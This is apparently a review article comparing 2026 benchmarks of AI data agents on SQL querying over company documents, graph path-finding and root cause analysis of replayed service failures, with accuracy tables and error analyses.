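The simulator logs every operation so that the reference answers can be checked, and hides the log from the agents under test. For each task, a panel of language models drafts a reference query and debates it using the log. The query then goes through automatic checks, one of which adds rows to a frozen copy of a table and reruns the query. If the answer changes, the query was reading the copy, and the task is discarded.

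In the simulated companies, 93% of the documents include fragments of SQL, and 91% of the facts that a task requires name the exact table, column or code. Real memos are seldom that explicit, so the test is mostly about finding the right rule and probably overstates how well agents turn vague prose into a query. The simulation also contains errors. In about 4% of operations in the six smaller companies and 7% in Retail-1000, the language model produced something that didn't fit its instructions or the data, most often a document with figures or column descriptions that contradict the tables. These errors don't change the reference answers, which come from the finished database, but they could mislead an agent that trusts the documents.

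### What the documents add

Zhang and colleagues tested a small open-weight model (Gemma 4 26B), a much larger one (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and a leading commercial model (Claude Opus 5.5), three times per task at each of four levels of access:

- Schema only: the model gets the question and the definitions of all the tables, and writes one SQL query. It can try again once if the query crashes.
- One document: the same, plus the document that a keyword search ranks highest.
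- Search tools: an agent can search the tables, documents and glossary, read what it finds and run queries.
- Files: an agent explores the database and the documents from a command line.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all tasks and for three of the companies.

| Model | Access | All tasks | Retail-1000 | Music store | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Schema only | 33.3 | 22.0 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
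| | One document | 42.3 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 47.4 |
| | Search tools | 54.6 | 34.9 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| | Files | 47.1 | 23.7 | 50.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Schema only | 41.9 | 30.6 | 14.3 | 77.2 |
| | One document | 56.2 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| | Search tools | 76.6 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| | Files | 77.7 | 71.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Schema only | 54.6 | 54.3 | 15.5 | 82.5 |
| | One document | 71.2 | 68.3 | 42.9 | 80.7 |
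| | Search tools | 86.6 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 86.0 |
| | Files | 88.8 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 86.0 |

The music store is the clearest case. With only the schema, all three models scored between 14% and 17%, although Opus was far ahead of Gemma elsewhere. Revenue excludes nightly purchases by test accounts, and the store paid some refunds without recording them in the database. No model could work that out from column names. Once the agents could read the files, Gemma reached 50%, DeepSeek 86% and Opus 94%, so the stronger models gained much more from the same documents.

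Giving the models one retrieved document raised overall accuracy by 9 to 17 points while adding very little text, and search tools added another 12 to 20 points. In logistics, however, one document lowered the scores of all three models, by 19, 14 and 2 points, though some of that could be chance because there were only 19 tasks. The document that a keyword search ranks first may also be outdated. Across the seven companies, 64% of tasks have an outdated version of a necessary fact somewhere in the documents or the glossary.

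A task from the simulated bank shows how catalogue metadata can lead to an answer. The user asks for a ranking of districts by "Net Deposit Inflow". No column has that name. The glossary lists the term and points to the bank's codebook, which defines it as credits minus debits, leaving out loans (code `UVER`) and interest (code `UROK`). According to the codebook, ordinary transfers have no code at all. This matters because SQL treats a comparison with a blank as neither true nor false, so the obvious filter, "code is not UVER or UROK", silently drops every ordinary transfer. The reference query first turns blanks into empty text:

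```
WHERE COALESCE(k_symbol, '') NOT IN ('UVER', 'UROK')
```

An agent can find the term, read the definition and apply both exclusions, but still get the ranking wrong at this last step. On the bank's tasks, accuracy was 23 to 28 points higher with search tools than with the schema alone.

The models had little need for the glossary. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from the files, accuracy changed by less than 3 points for every model, because Opus and DeepSeek found the same definitions in the original documents. The simulator had extracted the glossary from those documents, so a glossary entry that agrees with a memo is not a second piece of evidence for the rule. In a real company, the entry may well have the same origin.

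Agents also need good search, because simple methods miss many of the necessary tables. In Retail-1000, a keyword search over table names, columns and descriptions put all the necessary tables among its top 50 results for only 55% of tasks. With the search tools, Opus made about 10 tool calls per task and DeepSeek made 26, yet Opus was right more often. Opus used more than twice as much input text per correct answer when it worked from raw files instead of the search tools, and the gain in accuracy was small enough to be noise.

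### Wrong answers, wrong formats and a wrong reference

Zhang and colleagues audited the runs with file access and found that 56% of Opus's failures and 61% of DeepSeek's had the right numbers in a form that the grading program rejected. For instance, the agent gave names where the reference had ID numbers, or left out a column that the reference query happened to include. Counting these answers as correct raises Opus's score to 94% and DeepSeek's to 90%. On three tasks that no model passed, 53 of the 54 runs had computed the right answer.

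That leaves real errors in about 6% of runs for Opus, 10% for DeepSeek and roughly 32% for Gemma, where they made up 61% of failures. Often an agent found one rule but missed another. In the music store, agents left out the test accounts but overlooked a separate document that excludes a six-hour outage. Others read a partial or outdated table, such as raw five-minute readings from a door sensor when the company keeps a table of daily visitors. The rest applied incomplete filters on dates or status codes.

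One question about Retail-1000 asks for several figures "as of August 21, 2026", including the number of Bronze members in the loyalty scheme. On August 26 the chain moved members between tiers, and the update overwrote the old tiers in the members table, which now has 880 Bronze members. A separate history table, which records when each tier applied, gives 826 for August 21. In all 12 of its runs, Opus answered 880 and got the other seven columns right. The history table appeared in its search results in two runs, but Opus never queried it. DeepSeek also failed all 12 of its runs.

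The draft reference answer was also 880, because the language models that wrote it had made the same mistake. The error was found only because the log recorded the August 26 update. Without the log, the benchmark would have marked Opus right. This weakens one argument that Zhang and colleagues make for their reference answers, that strong agents agree with them in 90% to 94% of runs, since agents and references can agree because they share an error. The checks against the log are much better evidence that the reference answers are correct.

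The case also shows that which table is authoritative can depend on the date. In the coffee shop, the agent should use the live table and ignore the snapshot. Here the live table is right for today's tiers but wrong for August's, and the answer is in a history table whose name begins with `snap_`. A rule such as "prefer the live table" would fail because the agent has to check which table is right for the date in question. Someone investigating a security incident has the same problem when the records show who holds an administrator role now, but not who held it on the night of the attack.

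The loyalty question is only one task, though. On eleven Retail-1000 questions that combine several rules, Opus with search tools was right in 30 of 33 runs (91%), slightly above its average for that company. The loyalty question could account for all three failures. DeepSeek got 76% and Gemma 33%, which suggests that combining rules is hard for weaker models but no longer a general problem for Opus.

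### Values buried in text

Agents go wrong in different places on the Data Agent Benchmark. Ma and colleagues based it on interviews with customers of PromptQL, a commercial data agent, in six industries. They built four difficulties from the interviews into public datasets: data spread over several databases, identifiers that don't match, values buried in free text, and questions that require specialist knowledge. In a collection of book reviews, for example, they deleted the columns for publisher and publication date and had a language model work the values into a written description. They also changed the book identifiers, so that book 123 became `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in the other. The original data gave them exact answers to their 54 questions.

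In the March 2026 version, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the five models in the main test, at 38% on a single try. Claude Opus 4.6, tested separately, scored 44%. GPT-5.5's 57%, mentioned earlier, comes from a later version. These scores may be slightly too high, because the grading program only checks that the right answer appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent that lists the right five books and three wrong ones passes.

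The mix of errors shifted between the two versions:

| Cause of wrong answer | March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data chosen | 15% | 11% |
| Plan that could not have worked | 40% | 31% |
| Faulty implementation | 45% | 57% |

This is only weak evidence that newer models plan better while still making mistakes in the code, because the agents differ between the versions and a language model assigned the categories each time.

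Many of the implementation errors involve text patterns. In a dataset of cancer patients, agents searched for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE", which put women in the wrong group without any error message. Three questions on patents require reading dates in varied wording, such as "dated 5th March 2019". None of the five agents in the March test got any of these questions right in 50 tries per question. All five relied on fixed text patterns, and none tried a library for reading dates or asked a language model to extract them. Agents also almost never succeeded on the hardest stock-market questions, even though they made more than 50 tool calls.

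Better metadata did help agents find data. PromptQL examines the databases in advance and describes their columns and how their tables relate. Using Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 51%, against 44% for the plain agent with the same model. It raised the score from 40% to 80% on restaurant reviews, and from 40% to 60% on the stock-market data, which has thousands of tables. Both scored zero on patents, and on software packages PromptQL scored zero against the plain agent's 40%. The company behind PromptQL ran this comparison itself, with five tries per question, and the packages dataset has only two questions, so the figures for individual datasets are uncertain.

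Agents seldom choose the wrong data in this benchmark, while in SynthCorp missed rules and wrong tables are prominent among the real errors. Differences in design explain most of this gap. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a description of every database and hints about how the data had been altered, and none of their four difficulties involves an outdated copy of a table. An agent that is good at finding the only table with stock prices may still choose badly among four tables that all seem to have them.

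### When the model already has the right plan

It is hard to tell from a wrong answer whether an agent planned badly or carried out a good plan badly. In *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by giving models the plan. They wrote 371 questions about tables in scientific papers, mostly on AI, and a plan for answering each one. The plans use five kinds of step: select values, compute, branch on a condition, loop over a list, and return the answer. They average about 10 steps, and the longest has 27.

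One task is to find which language is hardest for the speech model Qwen2-Audio, and which other models have a different hardest language. The plan is to select Qwen2-Audio's rows, average its four accuracy scores for each of eight languages, and take the language with the lowest average, which is Korean. The next step is to do the same for every other model and keep those with a different result, which are GPT-4o-mini (Russian) and its audio version (Cantonese). No step is difficult, but there are dozens of numbers to pick out and average, and one mistake can change the answer.

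Without a plan, the best of 24 models, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, got 76.8% right, and most failures came from misunderstanding the question. Wang and colleagues found that giving models a correct plan brought only limited gains, because the models still made errors in carrying out the long chains of steps. They also found that imposing a plan can disrupt a model's own way of reasoning. Some of the failures with a plan may therefore come from the imposed format, which makes it harder to separate errors of understanding from errors of execution. The models date from 2025, so current ones may well execute such plans better.

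Writing code did not help on SciTaRC. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 69.3% when it reasoned in words, but 36.1% when it had to write a program. This doesn't mean that agents should stop using SQL, because SciTaRC's tables are raw typesetting code with irregular layouts, which a program has to parse before it can calculate anything. Tables in a database are already parsed. The result is more like the "FEMALE" error, where code also had to handle text with no fixed pattern.

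### Picking out the finding that matters

All these benchmarks give the model a question, but much of an analyst's work is deciding which result deserves attention. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on that by giving them its own staff's tasks and grading the output as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October round, in which the models did better on clearly defined tasks, including data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

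GPT-6 Astra's failure on another task is more worrying. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. The number and the arithmetic were presumably right, but Astra misidentified the cause and raised a false alarm about a problem it had created.

Newer models still have this problem. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models still had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch is a single organisation with a small set of tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

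Search and stronger models help most when the agent can see that it lacks information. For example, when it finds an undefined term like "Net Deposit Inflow", it looks in the glossary. The loyalty tiers gave no sign that anything was missing, because the members table had a tier for everyone. Astra's blank runs gave no sign either, once Astra had taken them for a result. More search is unlikely to fix such errors unless the harness makes the agent look, for example by requiring it to check when a table last changed before it answers a question about a past date.

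## Controlled tests on graphs

To test whether a model can follow links, researchers usually invent a graph, because they can then compute the right answer to any question about it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, did this for a benchmark called NLGraph. One of its questions lists eight two-way links between seven numbered nodes, shown here in a different order:

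```
5-6  1-3  2-5  0-4  1-6  3-5  1-2  2-6
```

The question is whether a path exists between node 4 and node 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes and gave the route 4, 0, 6, 2, 5. Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) quote this example to explain mistakes that newer models make with software diagrams. Step by step, the route looks like this:

| Step | In the list? |
|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | yes |
| 0 to 6 | no |
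| 6 to 2 | yes |
| 2 to 5 | yes |

Node 4 links only to node 0, and node 0 has no other link. The remaining five nodes form a separate group, so the right answer is no. GPT-4 gave that answer in the same year. An agent that made this mistake with a dependency graph could report that a flawed library affects the payment service when the two aren't connected.

### Why paths are hard to follow in text

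A model that reads a shuffled list of links has to scan all of it to find one node's neighbours. Even in this short list, node 6 appears in the first, fifth and eighth links. The model also has to keep track of which neighbours it has checked and repeat the search for each new one. Errors accumulate with each hop. If a model got each hop right 95% of the time (an invented figure), it would complete a 3-hop path 86% of the time and a 15-hop path only 46% of the time.

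When a model is asked whether a path connects two nodes, a correct "no" usually takes more work than a correct "yes". The search can stop once it reaches the target, but to rule out a path, the model has to check every node it can reach from the starting node.

Early models may also have judged whether two nodes were connected by counting how often the text mentioned each one. Wang, Feng and colleagues suspected this shortcut because nodes with many links are more likely to be connected. They tested for it with chains, whose two ends are connected but appear only once each, and with pairs of nodes from separate dense groups, which appear often but aren't connected. Average accuracy was 78% on ordinary questions, 55% on chains and 71% on dense groups. Path length could also explain the result for chains, because the two ends are as far apart as possible. When the prompt included worked solutions,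 accuracy on chains fell by more than half but barely changed on dense groups, which suggests that path length was at least part of the problem.

### Link order and format

The accuracy of early models on graph problems depended heavily on the order in which the text listed the links, even though the order doesn't change the graph. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same links in several orders. With the links in random order, the model was 78.4% accurate at judging whether two nodes were connected. Accuracy rose to 89.4% in breadth-first order, which lists one node's links, then those of its neighbours, and so on. On shortest-path problems, the same change raised accuracy from 30.1% to 51.3%. In *GraphSOS* (2025), even a model trained specially on graphs changed its answer about a citation graph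 when the order changed.

Later reasoning models seem less sensitive to graph format, at least on average. In *GTA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote each graph in four formats, including an adjacency list and a table of zeros and ones. The gap between the best and worst format was 9.2 points for QwQ-32B but only 2.8 for o3-mini and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1. Gaps were larger on some single tasks. Accuracy in judging whether two nodes in a sparse graph are connected ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format. The graphs were also small, with at most 60 nodes.

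Attarwala and colleagues tested the effect of order on somewhat newer models. They described the parts of a program and the links between them, and asked for formal rules that the program must obey. Across five orders, GPT-5 wrote between 77 and 82 correct rules out of 115, Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 79 and 82, and DeepSeek V3.1 between 30 and 85. For DeepSeek, the order mainly affected how it wrote the rules, not how it read the graph. In its worst order, 64 of its rules were invalid, many because they lacked a required opening declaration, but it made 12 navigation errors, the same number as in its best order.

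### Long paths and early stopping

For 2026 models, path length is a bigger problem than link order. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) scattered the reference lists of real papers published since April 2026 through prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. They padded most prompts with unrelated text, such as source code or essays. Paths could follow citations between the papers in either direction. The models had to say whether two papers were connected, pick the connected paper from four candidates, or count all the papers connected to a given one.

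When the path between the two papers had four papers on it, including both ends, GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models got 63% to 66% of all questions right. These models never answered a counting question correctly, but those made up 32 of the 100 questions, so they got nearly all the others right. With eight papers on the path, their scores fell to between 39% and 48%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the eight models, stayed above 80% up to 16 papers and dropped to 59% at 32.

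On yes-or-no questions with 16 or 32 papers, both GPT-5.6 models and all the Qwen models answered "no" almost every time. In a separate test with mixed path lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected every false connection but recognised only 32% of the real ones.

Tran and Saparov suspected that the models were ending their searches early, and tested this by adding a "none of these" option, which was never correct, to the multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 68% to 14% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 72% to 15% for the smallest Qwen model, and both wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. So the two weaker models could often find the path when the options implied that one existed, but stopped searching when they could answer "none of these". Asking for more reasoning effort helped only GPT-5.6 Luna, which improved from 38% to 48% across all question types.

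This error is the reverse of the invented link in NLGraph, and it is probably more dangerous in triage, because an agent that wrongly concludes that no live service relies on `libparse` has a reason to downgrade a critical finding. A full impact assessment is harder still, because the agent must find every component that relies on the library. The counting questions are the closest test of this task, and even Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 79% on groups of 100 papers to 25% on groups of 250.

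### Navigation tools

An agent can read a complete graph as text in its prompt or explore it through simple tools. *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) compared models using each approach.

The first test used ten 10-by-10 grid mazes in which half the cells were walls. One tool listed the open cells next to a given cell, and another joined the visited cells into a route. The second test had 120 questions about random graphs of up to 100 nodes, with meaningless strings of letters as labels so that general knowledge could not help. Its tools could find a node by a property, list its neighbours, list a property's values and record a note.

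| Model | Mazes, no tools | Mazes, tools | Graph questions, no tools | Graph questions, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 15.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 17.5% | 29.2% |
| o3-mini | 10 of 10 | not tested | 22.5% | not tested |
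| o4-mini | 10 of 10 | not tested | 49.2% | not tested |

The maze results make the tools look slightly better than they are, because each cell came with its straight-line distance to the goal, which helped the agent choose a direction, and the second tool assembled the final route. On the random graphs, tools raised the share of fully correct answers for all five models that had them. But average F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell for all five (from 0.48 to 0.43 for GPT-4.1), although the paper's text describes it as improving.

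The case for tools is stronger on larger graphs. As the graphs grew from 100 to 500 nodes, GPT-4.1's score with tools fell only from 29.2% to 26.7%. Without tools, its score fell to 10.8%, and o4-mini's fell from 49.2% to 4.2%, even though the graph still fitted in the prompt. The larger graphs also had more node types and properties, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Ghandi and colleagues describe three recurring failures, without counting them:

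- Models without tools often read the first few links of a node and abandoned the search, even when the answer was among that node's other links.
- They also chose the wrong starting node, or invented one, which spoiled every later step.
- Models in both conditions sometimes gathered the right evidence but gave a conversational answer instead of the required format. Wrong formats also caused many of the failures in the simulated companies.

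The last failure may explain why F1 fell with tools, if badly formed answers received no credit. That failure would matter less to a person reading the answer than to a program.

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the two reasoning models never had tools. The tools were also deliberately basic. No model with tools answered any of the ten node-counting questions, although a one-line database query can count nodes.

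### When the names mean nothing

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, gave agents a full query language and had them answer questions about knowledge graphs of real data, which store facts as links between named things. One graph was Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions. The researchers also made a copy of Rhea that kept the links but replaced the names of all classes, properties and items with meaningless codes.

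The table shows how many points each agent's accuracy fell on the masked copy. The last column shows how often the model could write a correct query for the original Rhea from memory, without tools.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Correct queries from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.1 | 4.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.9 | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.5 | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.2 | 24.8% |
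| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.8 | 46.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 26.5 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.1 | 0.0% |

Qwen3-Coder probably had little to lose, since it scored only 1.6% on a similar set of questions about proteins.

Masking Rhea's names prevents a model from using any names it memorized in training and from inferring what a property means from a descriptive name. Memorization alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because Sonnet had the highest memory score but its performance dropped comparatively little. The memory scores are rough, though, because many replies from the weaker models contained no usable query.

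With normal names, Sonnet scored 96% and Qwen3.8 92%, but with masked names they scored 68% and 30%. Sonnet could evidently work out much of the structure by querying the data, while Qwen3.8 depended far more on the names. The drop suggests that a high score on a well-known database is a poor guide to how the agent will do with a company's private abbreviations. It doesn't show that an agent ignores structure when the names are clear, since a person would also struggle with a database full of codes.

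Descriptive names can also mislead, as the "test" tag on `libparse` did. Attarwala and colleagues found that models wrote fewer correct rules when the request resembled the names of irrelevant parts of the program. They found no such effect for most of their other measures of similarity.

### What automatic checks catch

Orzechowski and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an ontology can catch an agent's mistakes. An ontology is a formal description of what kinds of things a graph contains and how they may relate. It might include the rules that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person. A program can check each of the agent's queries against these rules and flag any conflict.

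The paper illustrates the check's outcomes with invented queries about Dublin. If the agent looks up Dublin's birth date to find when the city was founded, the check catches the error. If the agent correctly looks up the population but the ontology doesn't list that property, the check raises a false alarm. If someone asks who founded Dublin and the agent looks up who was born there, the check misses the error because people can be born in cities.

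The researchers applied several checks to 3,383 answers about UniProt, a protein database. About 15.5% of the answers were wrong, so a check that flagged answers as wrong at random would be right about that often.

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniProt's published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Rules derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
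| LLM judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |

The published ontology, written by experts, detected errors hardly better than chance and raised nearly five false alarms for each error it caught. Two annotators examined 32 false alarms raised by published ontologies across four public graphs, including UniProt, and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of these, the ontology lacked a term used in the data. In the other 11, the check treated missing information as a violation. The mismatch was worse on a private graph of nearly a billion facts, where most of the data used different names from the ontology. Sonnet answered every question about that graph correctly, but the check flagged 71% of its answers.

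The annotators also looked at 64 errors on the same four graphs that no check had flagged, and agreed on the type of 41. In 21 of those 41, the agent had followed a wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it had used a wrong filter or scope. Every step in a wrong path can be legal, so rules about legal steps will not catch it.

The LLM judge also read the question and caught more errors, but a flag helps only if the agent responds well to it. After one retry, the judge's flags had led agents to fix 40 wrong answers and spoil 83 correct ones. The published ontology's flags led to 28 fixes and 5 spoiled answers, because agents mostly kept their correct answers when it wrongly flagged them.

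### From invented graphs to real ones

Synthetic tests seem to be better at predicting what agents will find difficult than how often they will fail. Accuracy falls as paths get longer in NLGraph's small numbered graphs, in GraphNIAH's citations and in the program diagrams. On the diagrams, model-written rules were correct 76.9% of the time when they required no links, 46.7% when they required two and 6.3% when they required three, though the last figure comes from only 126 attempts.

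The scores themselves transfer poorly from one set of questions to another. On UniProt, Sonnet correctly answered 95.6% of the questions generated from templates but only 11.8% of those written by people. Both sets used the same database, so the gap came from the questions. The researchers had screened out generated questions with more than one plausible reading, while the human-written ones came from a published collection. Scoring required an exact match, which may have marked reasonable answers to loosely worded questions as wrong, but the paper doesn't say how much of the gap this explains.

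Artificial errors are also a poor guide to the ones agents make. Orzechowski and colleagues planted faults in correct queries, and the published ontology caught 60% of these faults, compared with 19% of the agents' own errors. Most planted faults made the query return nothing, whereas the agents' wrong queries nearly always returned plausible results.

Even GraphNIAH is partly artificial. It uses real papers and citations, but Tran and Saparov left out any paper that would have created a second route between two others. A real dependency graph often has several routes between two components, so a model that misses one link may still find the connection. On the other hand, the links in all these tests are correct by definition, while real service graphs can be incomplete or out of date, and agents auditing real code sometimes invent dependencies.

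A recursive query like the one for `libparse` follows fifteen links as easily as two, so long paths are probably not the main danger for an agent that can query a graph database. The agent still has to decide which kind of link to follow and in which direction, and the 21 wrong paths that the annotators identified came from agents that used a query language.

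## Finding the cause of replayed service failures

Root cause analysis, the search for the component where a failure began, also consists mostly of choosing which links to follow and in which direction. A web shop may be made up of dozens of small programs, or services, that call one another over a network. If `checkout` relies on `payment` and `payment` breaks, `checkout` starts to return errors too, and so does whatever relies on `checkout`. Errors spread backwards along the links of the dependency graph, so the service with the most visible errors may be several links away from the one that broke.

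An agent usually works from several kinds of records. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use or requests per minute. Logs are lines of text that services write as they run. Call records show which service called which, how long the call took and whether it worked. (Engineers also call these traces, but they are different from the trace of an agent's own steps.) An inventory lists the services, the pods (the running copies of a service) and the nodes (the machines that host the pods).

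In a replay, researchers or competition organisers break something in a test system on purpose, record what happens, and later give the recording to an agent. They know the right answer because they caused the fault. A wrong answer is both a false alarm and a miss, since it blames a healthy component and overlooks the broken one. Every recording contains a fault, so replays can't show how often an agent would blame a component when nothing was wrong.

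### Fifteen methods on the same 90 cases

Developers of diagnostic agents have mostly tested them on their own data against a few other methods. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, ran fifteen methods on the same benchmark, RCAtlas, which has 90 cases from eight public datasets. Services are at fault in 59 of them, pods in 20 and nodes in the other 11. Each method receives the time period of the incident, a period before it, the inventory and the records, and returns a ranked list of suspected components. The main score is the share of cases in which the first component listed is correct. If the reference answer is a service, naming one of its pods also counts as correct.

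Three of the methods are simple harnesses that leave the reasoning to the model:

- One-shot puts the inventory, the metrics that moved, call statistics, log messages and system events into a single prompt. The model answers without tools.
- The SQL agent lets the model query the raw records, up to 100 times.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the model write and run its own analysis code.

Five more are published agents built for this task, which fix part of the investigation in advance through written procedures, set stages or teams of sub-agents. The other seven use statistics or causal models and no language model. The table gives the percentage of cases with a correct first answer, averaged over GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 where a method uses a language model. (Codex did not run with Haiku, nor mABC with DeepSeek.)

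| Method | All cases | Services | Pods | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 63.6 |
| SQL agent | 72.8 | 79.7 | 63.9 | 52.5 |
| One-shot | 65.3 | 72.5 | 52.8 | 49.5 |
| Flow-of-Action | 53.3 | 66.7 | 28.3 | 27.3 |
| RCAgent | 49.3 | 59.3 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| RCA-Agent | 43.3 | 48.6 | 30.0 | 39.4 |
| DecompRCA | 28.5 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| mABC | 15.6 | 21.2 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| NSigma (best without a language model) | 38.9 | 33.9 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
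| RCD (worst without a language model) | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 15.2 |
| Random ranking | 5.5 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The simple harnesses scored 65% to 77%, the purpose-built agents 16% to 53%, and the methods without a language model 6% to 39%. On node faults, the agents mentioned the right node in 85% to 90% of runs but mostly blamed a pod or service running on it. NSigma did better on pods than on services because it looks for metrics far above their usual level, and a memory shortage in a pod shows up in that pod's own metrics.

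A separate experiment had a similar result. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents with the same model, Qwen3.5 Plus, on 500 faults in a ticket-booking system. Three general-purpose agents got 78% to 80% right, and a fourth, which follows a fixed plan, got 65%. The five agents built for diagnosis got 43% to 53%.

Stronger models raise the scores further. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex scored 87.0% on RCAtlas and the SQL agent scored 84.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% with Codex, slightly more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 85.6% and cost about five cents a case. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the Claude Fable and Opus models, so the best current result may be higher.

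Raising the reasoning effort gained the SQL agent and Codex only 2 to 4 points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long, whereas replacing Luna with Sol gained 14 to 18 points. The smaller gain could be due to chance, because it amounts to two to four cases and Codex with Luna varied from 62% to 76% over three identical runs. Both changes led the agents to query the broken component in only two to five more cases per hundred. The agents with Luna had often queried that component already, but Sol was better at recognising it as the cause.

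### Refused connections between cart and inventory

In one RCAtlas case, an online shop's front end calls `cart`, and `cart` calls `inventory` to check stock. The routing entry for `inventory` matched none of its pods, so `cart` could no longer reach it. `inventory` reported no errors of its own. It simply stopped receiving requests, while `cart` produced errors that customers could see. Two kinds of line in `cart`'s log give the cause away:

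| Line in the log of `cart` | Before the fault | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to `inventory` refused | 43 | 609 |
| Stock look-up succeeded | 3,205 | 0 |

All three simple harnesses named `inventory`, even with Luna, the weakest of the models. One-shot had these counts in its prompt and cited them. The SQL agent searched the logs for errors, found the refused connections, then checked the requests to `inventory`. They had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to 109 in the first half-minute of the fault, and then to none. Codex wrote a script that compared every component before and during the fault, then read the logs around the start of the fault. `inventory` was still serving requests at 01:59:22, and `cart` began getting refusals at 01:59:23.

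Flow-of-Action wrongly blamed `cart`, which was visibly failing, after one round. The agent describes the incident, then follows whichever of twelve written procedures fits the description. Here its description was "microservice incident", which matched a general procedure that checks metrics, incoming requests and call records but not logs, so the model never received either count.

mABC missed the fault for another reason. It walks down the chain of calls and inspects the calls that each service receives, and `inventory` was receiving none. NSigma scores only rises, so the collapse in requests to `inventory` came 372nd out of 373 metrics.

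The example explains one failure, but it can't explain the whole gap. Flow-of-Action was designed to receive the type of fault with the alert and use it to pick a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would give away too much. The case also comes from the one dataset where Flow-of-Action did best, with 72.2% against 66.7% for Codex on twelve cases. With Luna, Flow-of-Action used the procedure without logs in ten of those twelve. Giving the model more freedom also doesn't always make it more accurate. Flow-of-Action's program dictates 51% of its model calls and RCA-Agent's dictates 29%, yet Flow-of-Action is more accurate. One-shot's model chooses none of what it reads, and One-shot is more accurate than both. Whether the decisive evidence reaches the model seems to matter more than who picks it.

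A better test would compare one agent with and without its procedure. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) did nearly that in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* They extracted the unusual readings for 78 cases in advance and gave them to GPT-5.2 with and without a five-step procedure. The model solved 11 cases with the procedure and 22 without it. After accounting for the number of comparisons, this difference could still be due to chance, but one step, the rule to prefer whichever component went wrong first, looks especially harmful. Deleting only that rule raised the count from 11 to 19.

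The rule is based on causes coming before their effects, but the recordings contain one fault after another, so the first odd readings in a window may be left over from the previous fault. Gopal and Krishnan suggest this explanation but have not tested it directly. Giving the model written rules about what each kind of fault looks like helped much more than the procedure did. They drew these rules from an analysis of failures on a sister system. With the rules, the model solved 33 cases without the procedure and 28 with it. The gain with the procedure in place did survive the correction.

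### How diagnoses go wrong

Lu and colleagues also read the traces of 154 failed runs of ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent. Two of them coded the errors in each run by hand, and their codes were identical for 144 runs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, covered more runs in less depth. They ran RCA-Agent with five models from 2025 on the 335 incidents of an older benchmark, OpenRCA. They had Claude sort the errors in all 1,675 runs and checked each label. The best model got 12.5% of incidents fully right, so nearly all of these runs were failures.

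The categories don't match exactly, but they line up roughly. A run can contain several errors.

| Error | Lu and colleagues, Qwen3.5 Plus (104 failed runs) | Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Kim and colleagues (1,675 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads what the data mean | 64 | 43 | 1,193 |
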